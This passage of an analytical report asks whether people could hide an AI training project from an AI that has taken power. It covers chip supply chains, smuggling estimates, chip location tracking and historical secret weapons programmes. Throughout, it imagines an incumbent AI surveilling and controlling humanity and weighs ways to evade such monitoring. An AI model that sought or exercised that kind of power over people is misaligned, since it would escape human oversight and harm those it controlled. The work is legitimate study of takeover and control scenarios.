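Production begins with a design. Nvidia leads in chip design, AMD is its main competitor, and Broadcom helps large data-centre operators design their own chips, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). Design needs much less machinery than manufacturing, but it is still hard to replace because the design software, the engineers' skills and the manufacturing process all have to fit together.

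A chip factory, or fab, then builds the design layer by layer on discs of silicon called wafers. Lithography machines use light to print the pattern of each layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Other machines deposit material, etch it away, clean the wafer and check the result. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an OECD finding that production can take more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, up to 500 specialised chemicals. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

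An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it. Advanced packaging then joins the memory and the processor into one unit. TSMC dominates this step too, and *How to Catch a GPU* finds no alternative at a comparable scale or yield (the share of chips that work). Finally, companies such as Supermicro and Dell build the accelerators into servers.

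| Step | Main suppliers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | A few leading companies |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | One supplier |
| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, KLA | A few suppliers |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | TSMC makes most advanced AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Three suppliers |
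| Advanced packaging | TSMC | One supplier at large scale |
| Server assembly | Supermicro, Dell, Asus and others | Many suppliers |

Ansari reports that in 2023 fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide could make chips with features below 14 nanometres, a class that includes all recent accelerators. An incumbent could therefore control the supply of new accelerators by watching these sites.

### Why a secret factory is implausible

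A fab needs complete production lines, spare parts, service engineers and constant adjustment. American legislators have tried to use this dependence to control chipmaking. The Match Act, a bill before Congress in late 2026, would require companies such as ASML to seek US permission before servicing restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned such servicing.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that secretly building a chip supply chain would be very difficult, and that international rules combined with whistleblower programmes might be enough to detect one. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that no covert fab could make frontier AI chips today, and that this will probably remain true for the next few years. Simpler fabs might become useful if AI needed less computing power, but they would still be larger and easier to find than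 the data centres that used their chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, judges it unlikely that anyone will invent a way to make AI chips without huge factories in the near term.

Older manufacturing methods would not need EUV machines. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, without them. An A100 has a little under a third of the computing power of an H100, so the example site of 10,000 H100e would need about 32,000 A100s. At 400 watts each, the chips alone would draw nearly 13 megawatts, compared with 7 megawatts for H100s. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, has about an eighth of the H100's computing power, so the site would need about 79,000 V100s, which would draw 24 megawatts.

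The number of wafers would not be the main problem. About 60 V100s fit on one wafer, so even if half the chips failed, 2,600 wafers would be enough, and large commercial fabs process tens of thousands a month. But even this small batch would require nearly the whole fab, and both the A100 and the V100 also use high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging.

China's experience is the best evidence of what a large state can do without the newest machines. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI compute in China, but this followed a pause in Nvidia's official exports, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The same source cautions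 that Huawei's rated speeds may not reflect real performance.

Huawei's output is still many times what the example site would need, since its Horinger data centre alone has 81,000 H100e. But Huawei has government support, an established chip industry to draw on and no need to hide its factories. A few hundred people in hiding would have none of these, so a counter-AI would almost certainly have to run on chips made by someone else.

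### Estimates of chip smuggling to China

The largest body of evidence on people obtaining controlled chips comes from China. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, but Chinese buyers have continued to get the chips.

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist extrapolated from reported cases to estimate how many AI chips were smuggled in 2024. Their median estimate was about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers claimed implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

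Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and uses two methods. It estimates that smugglers had moved AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI's first method starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say left the legal supply chain, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. In simplified form, the calculation is

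smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that came to light.

Epoch AI's median for the last term is about 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. The result is a median of 530,000 H100e. Multiplying this by 25% gives about 130,000, so the model in effect counts a little under half of the alleged chips as having reached China. This check is only rough, because multiplying medians does not generally give the exact median of the product.

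The other method starts with the sellers inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the estimated number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who did not go through these sellers. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI then averages the simulated results of the two methods, giving more weight to the first method.

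Both methods use several of the same cases, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Nobody has measured what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI based its guess of that share partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may differ a lot from the rate for chip smuggling.

Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total, one involving servers from Supermicro and the other a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, but Nvidia later counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. The other roughly 50,000 may have gone to China, but there may be another explanation, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went there.

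### What investigators found, and what they missed

Prosecutors can usually give more detail about a single case than a statistical estimate provides, but they have to prove their claims. In March 2026 the US government announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, over an alleged scheme to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Fortune (2026) reported in May that he had pleaded not guilty and that the company was not a defendant. Epoch AI notes that prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, in April and May 2025, though other passages suggest they believe the total was much higher. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes a separate federal case, also from March 2026, worth $170 million.

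Researchers who rely on public records find much smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit organisation that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, for a total of $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through other Asian countries between 2023 and 2025. At about $25,000 for an H100, $13.4 million would buy a little over 500 chips.

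C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume of purchases, because it counted only chips named in the available documents. Its study of university purchases also covered only about six months. But the buyers left these records even though the chips were restricted. For example, C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* describes a contract for four A100s that a state institute wanted for a communications platform.

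Customs data can point to smuggling without identifying any shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. The totals don't show who bought the chips, and some of the gap could come from differences in how the two countries record trade. An incumbent AI with both countries' customs data and bank payment records could look for the same mismatch company by company.

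### Would the same thing work against an incumbent?

Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled past the United States government is 66 times the 10,000 H100e of the example site. Even so, there are several reasons to doubt that a hidden project could get 10,000 H100e.

Chinese buyers were safe once the chips reached China, because selling chips under American export controls is not illegal there. Sellers advertised openly, and the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 of them in 2024. Under an incumbent AI, owning the chips could itself be a crime, so buyers would be in danger for as long as the project lasted.

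The buyers also had a lot of money. Epoch AI's third-largest case involved about 10,000 H100s, almost exactly the size of the example site. Those chips cost $250 million at manufacturers' prices, and smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times as much. People in hiding would have to raise that much money and move it through a financial system that the incumbent might control.

Enforcement was weak as well. The US agency responsible for export controls had a budget of $191 million in 2025. Grunewald and Fist calculated that the smugglers in three reported cases probably made $140 million in profit, more than double what the agency spent each year on enforcement. An incumbent could assign millions of AI copies to enforcement.

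The American estimates are also a poor guide for a secret project, because they count smuggling as successful once the chips are delivered, even if the deal is discovered later. Epoch AI points out that detecting a smuggler is easier than intercepting the goods, because one arrest can expose many earlier deals. An investigator who finds an old deal may also find the project's site.

If each purchase independently had a 25% chance of being traced, a project that made one purchase would have a 75% chance of staying hidden. With four purchases, the chance would fall to 0.75⁴ ≈ 32%, and with ten, to about 6%. The 25% is an illustration, since Epoch AI's figure refers to the share of chips, not the chance of tracing each deal. If an incumbent traced half of all purchases, a project that made four would have about a 6% chance of staying hidden.

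The evidence fits Incumbent 1 best. If a human government ruled only part of the world, other states might protect the project as China protected its buyers, and companies inside the government's territory might still break the rules for profit. An open market might still exist under Incumbent 2, but the incumbent could read every company's accounts. Incumbent 3 would have no reason to sell accelerators to people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that states could ban the production of new AI chips if they could not monitor it. An incumbent could instead ban sales to people and keep making chips for itself.

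The smuggling record gives one reason for optimism, because tens of thousands of chips may have disappeared from view even though Nvidia and the US government both had records of sales. An incumbent that inherited those records shortly after a takeover would also inherit their gaps. The AI Futures Project's estimate of how much compute China could hide also suggests that controls leave gaps, at least for a powerful state.

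### Chips that report where they are

New chips may soon close some of these gaps. To check a chip's location, a server in a known place sends it a coded message and measures how long the reply takes. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, so that another device cannot easily answer for it. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip cannot be further away than

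distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2.

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 300,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres. A slow connection can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. He thinks the software version is achievable in the near term, but expects a version that can resist determined tampering to need more research.

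A chip at an air-gapped site would never reply, so the incumbent would know that it had stopped responding but not where it was. If 2% of 20 million chips broke down or went into storage each year, 400,000 would stop responding, and the project's 10,000 would add only 2.5% to that number. They would stand out much more if most of them had belonged to the same few owners.

Remote disabling would be a greater danger. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip periodically needs a new digital licence and stops working properly if none arrives. Another would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed. An air gap would give no protection, because the chip would fail without a new licence. These designs need more research, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years before enough chips have the feature. An incumbent would not have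 to negotiate with chipmakers or governments, but it would still have to make the new chips and replace the old ones.

Nvidia has marketed location checks as a service rather than a restriction. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reported that customers could choose whether to install the software, and Wccftech reported that Nvidia said it had no kill switch. The software, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). At the end of November, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use it.

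Congress was also close to changing American law. In March 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none, but ZDNet Korea (2026) reported that this version did not require location tracking or remote shut-off. By the autumn the Senate had added the bill to its version of the annual defence act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to keep it in the final text. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, *US lawmakers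 criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, 2026). Congress still had to pass the defence act.

None of this would do much about chips people already own. TechRound reports that Nvidia's location checks come first to its Blackwell chips, which have better security features than the older Hopper and Ampere generations, which include the H100 and A100 respectively. People in hiding would therefore probably prefer older accelerators, even though these use more power for the same work.

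### The chips already in the world

Many AI chips already exist, but a few companies own most of them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Of the compute sold since 2022, 72% has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. An incumbent could take over the large data centres quickly because their locations are well known.

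The remaining 29% of about 20 million H100e is nearly 6 million, almost 600 times what the example site needs, but much of it belongs to other known companies. *How to Catch a GPU* divides the 4.5 million chips that analysts have not traced to a named company into 1.12 million in China and 3.36 million elsewhere. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not cover where owners keep their chips and leaves out smuggled ones. None of these figures shows that an unknown owner has 10,000 chips in one place.

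The stock is also growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equal to 2 million H100s. A later takeover would mean there were more chips in the world, but a smaller fraction of them would be outside the best-known data centres if the five largest owners keep increasing their share.

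Most of these estimates ignore consumer graphics cards, which are another source of chips. Shops have sold them to millions of people, and nobody keeps a full register. They have less memory than accelerators and much slower links to one another, so they are better suited to running a model than to training a large one. They could also be used for low-communication training, though this would create network traffic.

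### Wear and spare parts

A project that could not buy more chips would slowly lose the ones it had. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the typical life of an AI chip at only a few years. That figure probably reflects commercial habits as well as wear, since companies replace working chips when newer ones are much cheaper to run, while a hidden project would keep using its old ones.

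Meta's training of Llama 3 gives some idea of how often parts fail. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta blamed 148 of them on faulty accelerators and 72 on the accelerators' high-bandwidth memory. Software bugs, network equipment and other problems caused the rest. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 10,000 H100s would stop about once every five hours.

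Many of these faults go away after a restart. But if each of the 220 accelerator and memory faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost 1.3% of its 16,384 chips in 54 days, or about 9% a year. At that rate the example site would have about 6,200 working chips left after five years. To keep all 10,000 running for those five years, it would need about 4,500 spares, or about 1,500 if only a third of the faults were permanent. Meta's chips were new, so older ones might fail more often.

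An accelerator's high-bandwidth memory is hard to repair because it sits in the same package as the processor. When it fails, a small workshop can usually only replace the whole accelerator. Fans, power supplies and cables are easier to find because many ordinary businesses use them.

Each replacement accelerator bought after a takeover would give the incumbent another purchase to trace. The project could avoid this by storing spares in advance, which would raise the number of chips it needed at the start by 15% to 45% in this example. It could also leave failed chips unreplaced. Losing 9% of the chips a year would slow training only modestly at first, but a run that took a year on 10,000 H100s would take more than 19 months on the 6,200 left after five years.

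## Secret weapons programmes: how long they lasted and what exposed them

Nobody has ever had to hide an AI project from an AI in power, so the nearest precedents are the secret nuclear and biological weapons programmes that governments have run since the 1950s. Those programmes also needed scarce equipment, special buildings and hundreds or thousands of skilled people, and foreign intelligence services were looking for them.

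A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making this material is the hardest part of building one. Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235, and bomb-makers usually raise that share to about 90%. Most countries do this with centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and a chemical plant extracts it from the used fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons.

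### Nine programmes

The table counts years from the start of construction or, where a programme had no single main site, from the government's decision. "Hostile service" means any foreign intelligence service the builders wanted to hide the programme from, even a friendly country's. Services rarely announce when they learn a secret, so the figures for when they found out are approximate.

| Programme | Start | Years until a hostile service knew | Years until public exposure | Size | What gave it away |
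|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Dimona reactor | 1957 | 3 | 3 | One reactor of about 40 MW, with a plutonium plant | A remark to American diplomats, then photographs from the ground |
| South Africa's bomb | 1974 | 3 | 3 for the test site, 19 for the bombs | About 1,000 people, six bombs | Satellite images of the test site; the government later disclosed the bombs |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | 1982 | 9 | 9 | 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers in the whole nuclear programme | A lost war, a defector and UN inspectors |
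| The Soviet Biopreparat network | 1973 | 16 | 19 | At least 30,000 people at about 40 sites | Defecting scientists |
| Libya and the Khan supply ring | 1995 | About 5 | 8 | Orders for 10,000 centrifuges | Informants among the suppliers, then a seized cargo |
| Iran's Natanz plant | About 2000 | 2 or less | 2 | Halls for about 50,000 centrifuges | An exiled opposition group's announcement, backed by satellite images |
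| Iran's Fordow plant | About 2006 | 3 or less | 3 | About 3,000 centrifuges | Western intelligence; the methods remain largely secret |
| Syria's Al Kibar reactor | 2001 | 6 | 6 | One reactor of about 25 MW | Photographs from an official's computer |
| North Korea's enrichment | Late 1990s | About 5 | About 5 for the programme, 13 for the plant | 2,000 centrifuges in the hall visitors saw in 2010 | Purchases abroad; the government later showed the plant to American scientists |

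The median programme stayed hidden from hostile intelligence services for five years. The nine programmes ran for a combined 52 years before those services knew of them, which gives a detection hazard of 9 ÷ 52, or about 17% a year. This figure is crude, partly because the cases are not independent. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge designs and parts to Libya, Iran and North Korea, so evidence about one customer could lead to another. The start dates are also debatable. Iran began centrifuge research in 1985, and counting Natanz from that year would lower the hazard to about 13%.

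### Iraq: missed despite inspections

In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and the Iraqi government began to enrich uranium in secret. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) puts the programme's cost over the next ten years at $5 billion to $10 billion. Davis and Kay both took part in the UN inspections that followed Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

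Iraqi engineers relied mainly on calutrons, machines that send a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 curves more sharply, so a collector can catch it separately. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then abandoned them because they were slow and wasted electricity, and declassified much of the design. Foreign experts did not expect anyone to revive the method. Intelligence agencies also assumed that its heavy electricity use would let them spot such a plant early, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*.

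IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, throughout this period. They checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, while scientists tested calutrons in other buildings at the same site. The agency had the authority to demand a special inspection but had never done so, and no member state had asked it to.

Iraq was building its main production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. The plant's 175 MW substation could supply about nine times what the example site of 10,000 H100e would draw. Power came in underground, and the plant had no air defences or rows of fences because the whole surrounding area was closed to the public. Even during the war, analysts thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge or missile plant. An American aircraft diverted from another mission happened to fire a few rockets at the largest building. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of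 people carrying equipment out, and the air force came back and destroyed the site.

The first UN team to visit Tarmiya, in Iraq, saw that it had been neither a centrifuge nor a missile plant. Meanwhile, an Iraqi electrical engineer fled the country and described a huge calutron project, which made the ruins much easier to interpret. On 28 June 1991, inspectors arrived unannounced at a military compound near Fallujah. Guards kept them out, but inspectors on a water tower saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. The team drove 30 kilometres around the compound and photographed the convoy, which was carrying calutron parts, while Iraqi security men shot at them. Iraq admitted the programme soon afterwards.

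Iraq's uranium enrichment plant at Tarmiya had eight of its planned 70 calutrons running, and Davis and Kay estimate that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. The plant's power supply and buildings could have given it away, but nobody was looking for a calutron plant. It had also barely started work, and at full power it would have given off far more heat. An AI already in power would be less likely to overlook a rival's training site, because it would know from its own data centres what such a site needs.

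### Al Kibar: found late, then destroyed

Syria began building a reactor in the desert near the Euphrates in about 2001, with help from North Korea. It closely resembled the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon, but the builders disguised its shape with plain outer walls and a flat roof. American analysts noticed the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was for.

In March 2007, according to press accounts, Israeli agents in Vienna copied files from a computer belonging to the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. The files included photographs of the reactor during construction. Analysts could then match details in the photographs to older satellite images, which made it clear that a previously ambiguous building was a reactor.

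Israel asked the United States to bomb a suspected reactor in Syria, but President Bush preferred diplomacy. American intelligence chiefs were confident that the building was a reactor but much less confident that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no plant to extract the plutonium. Israel destroyed it alone on 6 September 2007. Syria cleared the ruins and denied that the building had been a reactor. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the IAEA took several years to conclude that it had "very likely" been an undeclared reactor.

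Syria's six years of concealment ended about six months after one official's files leaked. Israel spent part of those six months seeking help and weighing the risk of a war with Syria. An incumbent AI would have neither reason to wait, since it would have no ally to persuade and the people hiding from it would have no army.

### Biopreparat: revealed by defectors

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned biological weapons, and the following year it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed drugs and vaccines. Its institutes also secretly worked on plague, anthrax, smallpox and other diseases as weapons. The convention had no inspectors. Western intelligence services had suspected a weapons programme since the 1970s, and an anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 strengthened their suspicions, but these were hard to confirm from overhead images, in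 which weapons and vaccine laboratories look much alike.

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He described Biopreparat's network and its work on antibiotic-resistant plague bacteria. British and American experts visited four of the sites in January 1991, and their hosts denied any work on weapons. But at one laboratory a technician told a British inspector that staff were working with smallpox, which the Soviet Union was supposed to keep only in Moscow. President Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992. Later that year Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, defected to the United States, and estimates of the programme's size come largely from him.

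Biopreparat shows that tens of thousands of people can keep a secret for 16 years if they live in a closed state. Soviet citizens could rarely travel abroad, and the security police watched anyone who worked on such projects. A counter-AI project could not stop its staff from travelling abroad, and the police would be working for the AI in power.

### What imagery, purchases, messages and people revealed

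Satellite images gave the first clear warning in only one of the nine cases, South Africa's. In 1977 the Soviet Union noticed what seemed to be a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert and alerted the United States. American spy satellites quickly photographed it, and analysts later agreed that it was for nuclear testing, according to the Wilson Center. South Africa abandoned the site under foreign pressure but later built six bombs. Elsewhere, images mostly confirmed what a person had already revealed. At Dimona, an Israeli official told the American ambassador that the site was a textile plant, but photographs by military attachés later clearly showed the reactor's dome.

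Alex Bollfrass, writing for the political science site Good Authority, compared Cold War intelligence estimates with what countries had built. Estimates were typically less accurate for programmes that relied heavily on imports, even though imports ought to leave a trail. American and British services watched Khan buy equipment for Pakistan and still underestimated the country's progress.

Iraq's record suggests one reason. Its engineers ordered large, unfinished iron cores for the calutrons from Europe through the State Electric Establishment and finished them in Iraq, so the suppliers had no reason to suspect a weapon. In 1989 American customs officers stopped an order of 27 vacuum pumps for Iraq, and experts guessed that they were for uranium enrichment, but nobody connected them to calutrons.

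Buying finished equipment is riskier than buying unfinished parts. Libya wanted a complete enrichment plant from A.Q. Khan's network, where at least one supplier was reportedly working for the CIA. In October 2003 American, British, German and Italian officials diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts to an Italian port, and two months later Libya gave up its weapons programmes. Building a training site with AI accelerators is closer to Libya's approach than to Iraq's purchase of rough castings, because chips have to be bought finished and an incumbent AI would recognise them at once.

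Public accounts rarely mention intercepted messages. According to press reports, American analysts noticed unusually heavy telephone traffic between North Korea and the Al Kibar area in 2004, but this did not lead them to identify the reactor. Intelligence services keep their methods secret, so interceptions may have mattered more than these accounts show.

People supplied the decisive evidence about Dimona, Iraq, Biopreparat and Libya. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reached a similar view in *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*. The study calls human sources the surest way to find a hidden weapons store, and even more valuable for finding secret production, because many more people know about production. South Africa's bomb project employed about 1,000 people in all and never more than 300 at once,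 and the study estimates that even an experienced state would need at least several hundred people.

### The programmes missing from the table

The table can't include programmes that nobody discovered, so it probably makes secrecy look harder than it is. If three more programmes each ran for 20 years without discovery, the nine discoveries would be spread over 112 programme-years instead of 52, and the detection hazard would fall from 17% to about 8% a year.

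Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes remain unknown. Governments want bombs partly for deterrence and prestige, which require others to know about the bombs. Of the ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce it. New leaders or changed circumstances have also prompted governments to reveal old programmes, as in Yugoslavia, Brazil and Libya.

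Neither reason applies as strongly to biological weapons, which bring no prestige, or to a counter-AI, which gains nothing from publicity before it is ready. Governments may also have dropped small projects that nobody later had reason to mention. Even the known programmes may have unknown parts. According to Mosaic's *How Iran Has Been Hiding Its Nuclear Programs* (2018), three nuclear experts studied documents that Israel had taken out of Iran and concluded that earlier American and IAEA findings about Iran's past work were wrong.

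But the table also leaves out programmes that intelligence services found early and stopped quietly. In the 1970s, for example, American pressure led South Korea to cancel its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. Historians write more about long deceptions than short ones, so a typical programme may stay hidden for less time than the famous ones did.

Researchers also disagree about how accurate intelligence estimates of nuclear programmes were. Bollfrass calculates that American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while West and East German ones were wrong about half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates of a country's progress have been ten times as common as overestimates. Koch's *Weapons grade* cites the political scientist Alexander Montgomery-Amo, who sees the opposite, a decades-old pattern of overestimating nuclear threats. Bollfrass and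 Montgomery-Amo may be measuring different things, since analysts can overestimate how many countries want a bomb and still underestimate the progress of those that try. Bollfrass's 90% also covers all kinds of estimates, including easy ones about countries with no programme, so it is not the chance of finding a hidden site.

### Protection that only a state could give

Every programme in the table had a government behind it. Iraq could close the land around Tarmiya and send guards to block UN inspectors. Israel's prime minister could assure the United States that Dimona was peaceful. In 1964 an American team spent about 11 hours at Dimona and, according to Haaretz, believed it had inspected every significant facility. Its hosts had not shown it the underground plant for extracting plutonium.

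Governments also protected the programmes after discovery. American intelligence had linked Dimona to weapons by December 1960, but later American reports treated the question as open until the late 1960s, according to Ynet's *Declassified documents reveal when US learned Israel was inching toward nuclear bomb*. Israel assembled its first devices in 1967, and President Nixon later accepted its undeclared arsenal. Iran kept enriching uranium at Natanz and Fordow for many years after the sites were exposed, despite sanctions and the Stuxnet computer worm, until Israel and the United States bombed both sites in 2025. North Korea has never stopped enriching uranium for long.

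Discovery would probably end a counter-AI project within days, whereas some weapons programmes continued after they were exposed. The time a programme stayed hidden from hostile intelligence services is therefore a better guide than its total length. Even that comparison is generous, because the states running these programmes had borders, police and friendly suppliers. Israel, for example, had help from France and Norway in building Dimona.

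Allison and Herzog distinguish three strategies for a state that wants a bomb. It can hedge by building up legal civilian technology and delaying the decision, it can hide, or it can sprint openly towards a weapon. If the incumbent AI held power worldwide, a rival project could only hide. If it ruled just part of the world, another government could also hedge or sprint, and its AI project would be much more like the historical cases.

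### Slow and divided watchers

The governments watching for secret programmes in these cases made mistakes that an AI already in power might not make. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) describes evidence that American officials had before they understood what Israel was building at Dimona. In April 1958, about six months after Israel signed its deal with France, the head of Israel's atomic energy commission mentioned plans for an "experimental" reactor to an American diplomat. Analysts assumed he meant a small research reactor that the United States was supplying. In June 1959, Norwegian officials told an American official that they had agreed to sell Israel heavy water, a material used in some reactors that make plutonium. A memorandum reporting this got no further than the middle levels of the State Department and the US Atomic Energy Commission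 until December 1960.

In July 1960, an employee of an American company told the US embassy in Israel about the Dimona reactor. The news took weeks to reach nuclear specialists in Washington, and the request for more information was handled as routine. Cohen and Burr think that discovering the reactor a year or two earlier might have ended the project, because the United States could have pressed France and Norway to withdraw.

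IAEA directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies, while the states that wrote the inspection rules expected those agencies to find secret sites and report them. Baker lists this expectation as one reason the early rules gave inspectors so little power to look for undeclared sites. After Iraq, the IAEA obtained wider access in many countries and began to rely on tips from national agencies. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a bomb under these stronger rules, and inspectors did detect undeclared activity there. The record is short because few states have tested the rules.

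An incumbent AI that already controlled the networks could bring together the diplomat's notes, the heavy-water memorandum and photographs of the site within seconds. If the remark of April 1958 had been enough to start a serious search, Dimona might have stayed secret for less than a year instead of nearly three. The five-year median is therefore probably too long for projects of similar size under an established AI ruler. It may be more accurate for projects under a human government that had just taken power and still relied on rival agencies.

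### Nuclear projects and AI projects

Nuclear work leaves physical traces. Particles settle on walls and in soil, and inspectors who wipe a surface with filter paper can often tell whether anyone enriched uranium there. Plants that extract plutonium release krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is very difficult to trap. The National Academies cite an IAEA study's estimate that air samplers could detect it more than 100 kilometres downwind in stable weather. An AI site would contain nothing comparable once its owners had removed the computers.

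Electricity use is harder to compare because it depends on the type of nuclear plant. To make ten bombs' worth of material a year, the National Academies estimate, a plutonium reactor would give off about 250 MW of heat, which satellites could detect. A centrifuge plant would need only about 300 kilowatts and 10,000 square metres of floor, like many ordinary commercial buildings. That much power would run only about 200 H100s and their supporting equipment. The example AI site, at 17 to 20 MW, would draw about 60 times as much as the centrifuge plant, so its power and heat would make it easier to find.

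Bomb material is hard to make without detection, but Allison and Herzog point out that a state can turn it into a weapon in small laboratories. In an AI project, the large training run is the most visible stage, and adapting an existing model takes far less equipment. People who already had good open-weight models would be in a similar position to a state with a hidden stock of plutonium.

A trained model is much easier to protect than plutonium in one respect, because it can be copied. When Israel bombed Al Kibar, Syria had no second reactor of that kind. A project that stored its weights in several places could lose its main site and keep years of work, though it would still need other chips to run the model. But each copy would give the incumbent another chance to capture the model.

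Bomb-makers have more choice of equipment than developers training AI at large scale, who need accelerators from a handful of companies. Iraqi engineers considered five ways of enriching uranium and rejected one partly because buying the parts would attract attention. Calutrons used materials and tools that any research laboratory could order.

However, stock accounts do not reveal every small theft. The National Academies calculate that if inspectors know a country's stock to within 2%, the country has a 94% chance of hiding about a fifth of that margin from them if they rely on accounts alone. For a stock of 20 million H100e, the margin is 400,000 and a fifth of it is 80,000, eight times what the example site needs. An incumbent could do better by recording the serial number of every new chip, so that any chip it found in the wrong place would be evidence.

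## Spies and insiders

An incumbent AI that didn't detect a counter-AI project from its heat or purchases might still learn about it from one of the project's members. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, had very heavy security and kept its secret from the public, Germany and Japan, but the Soviet Union had sources inside it.

### What the Manhattan Project kept secret, and from whom

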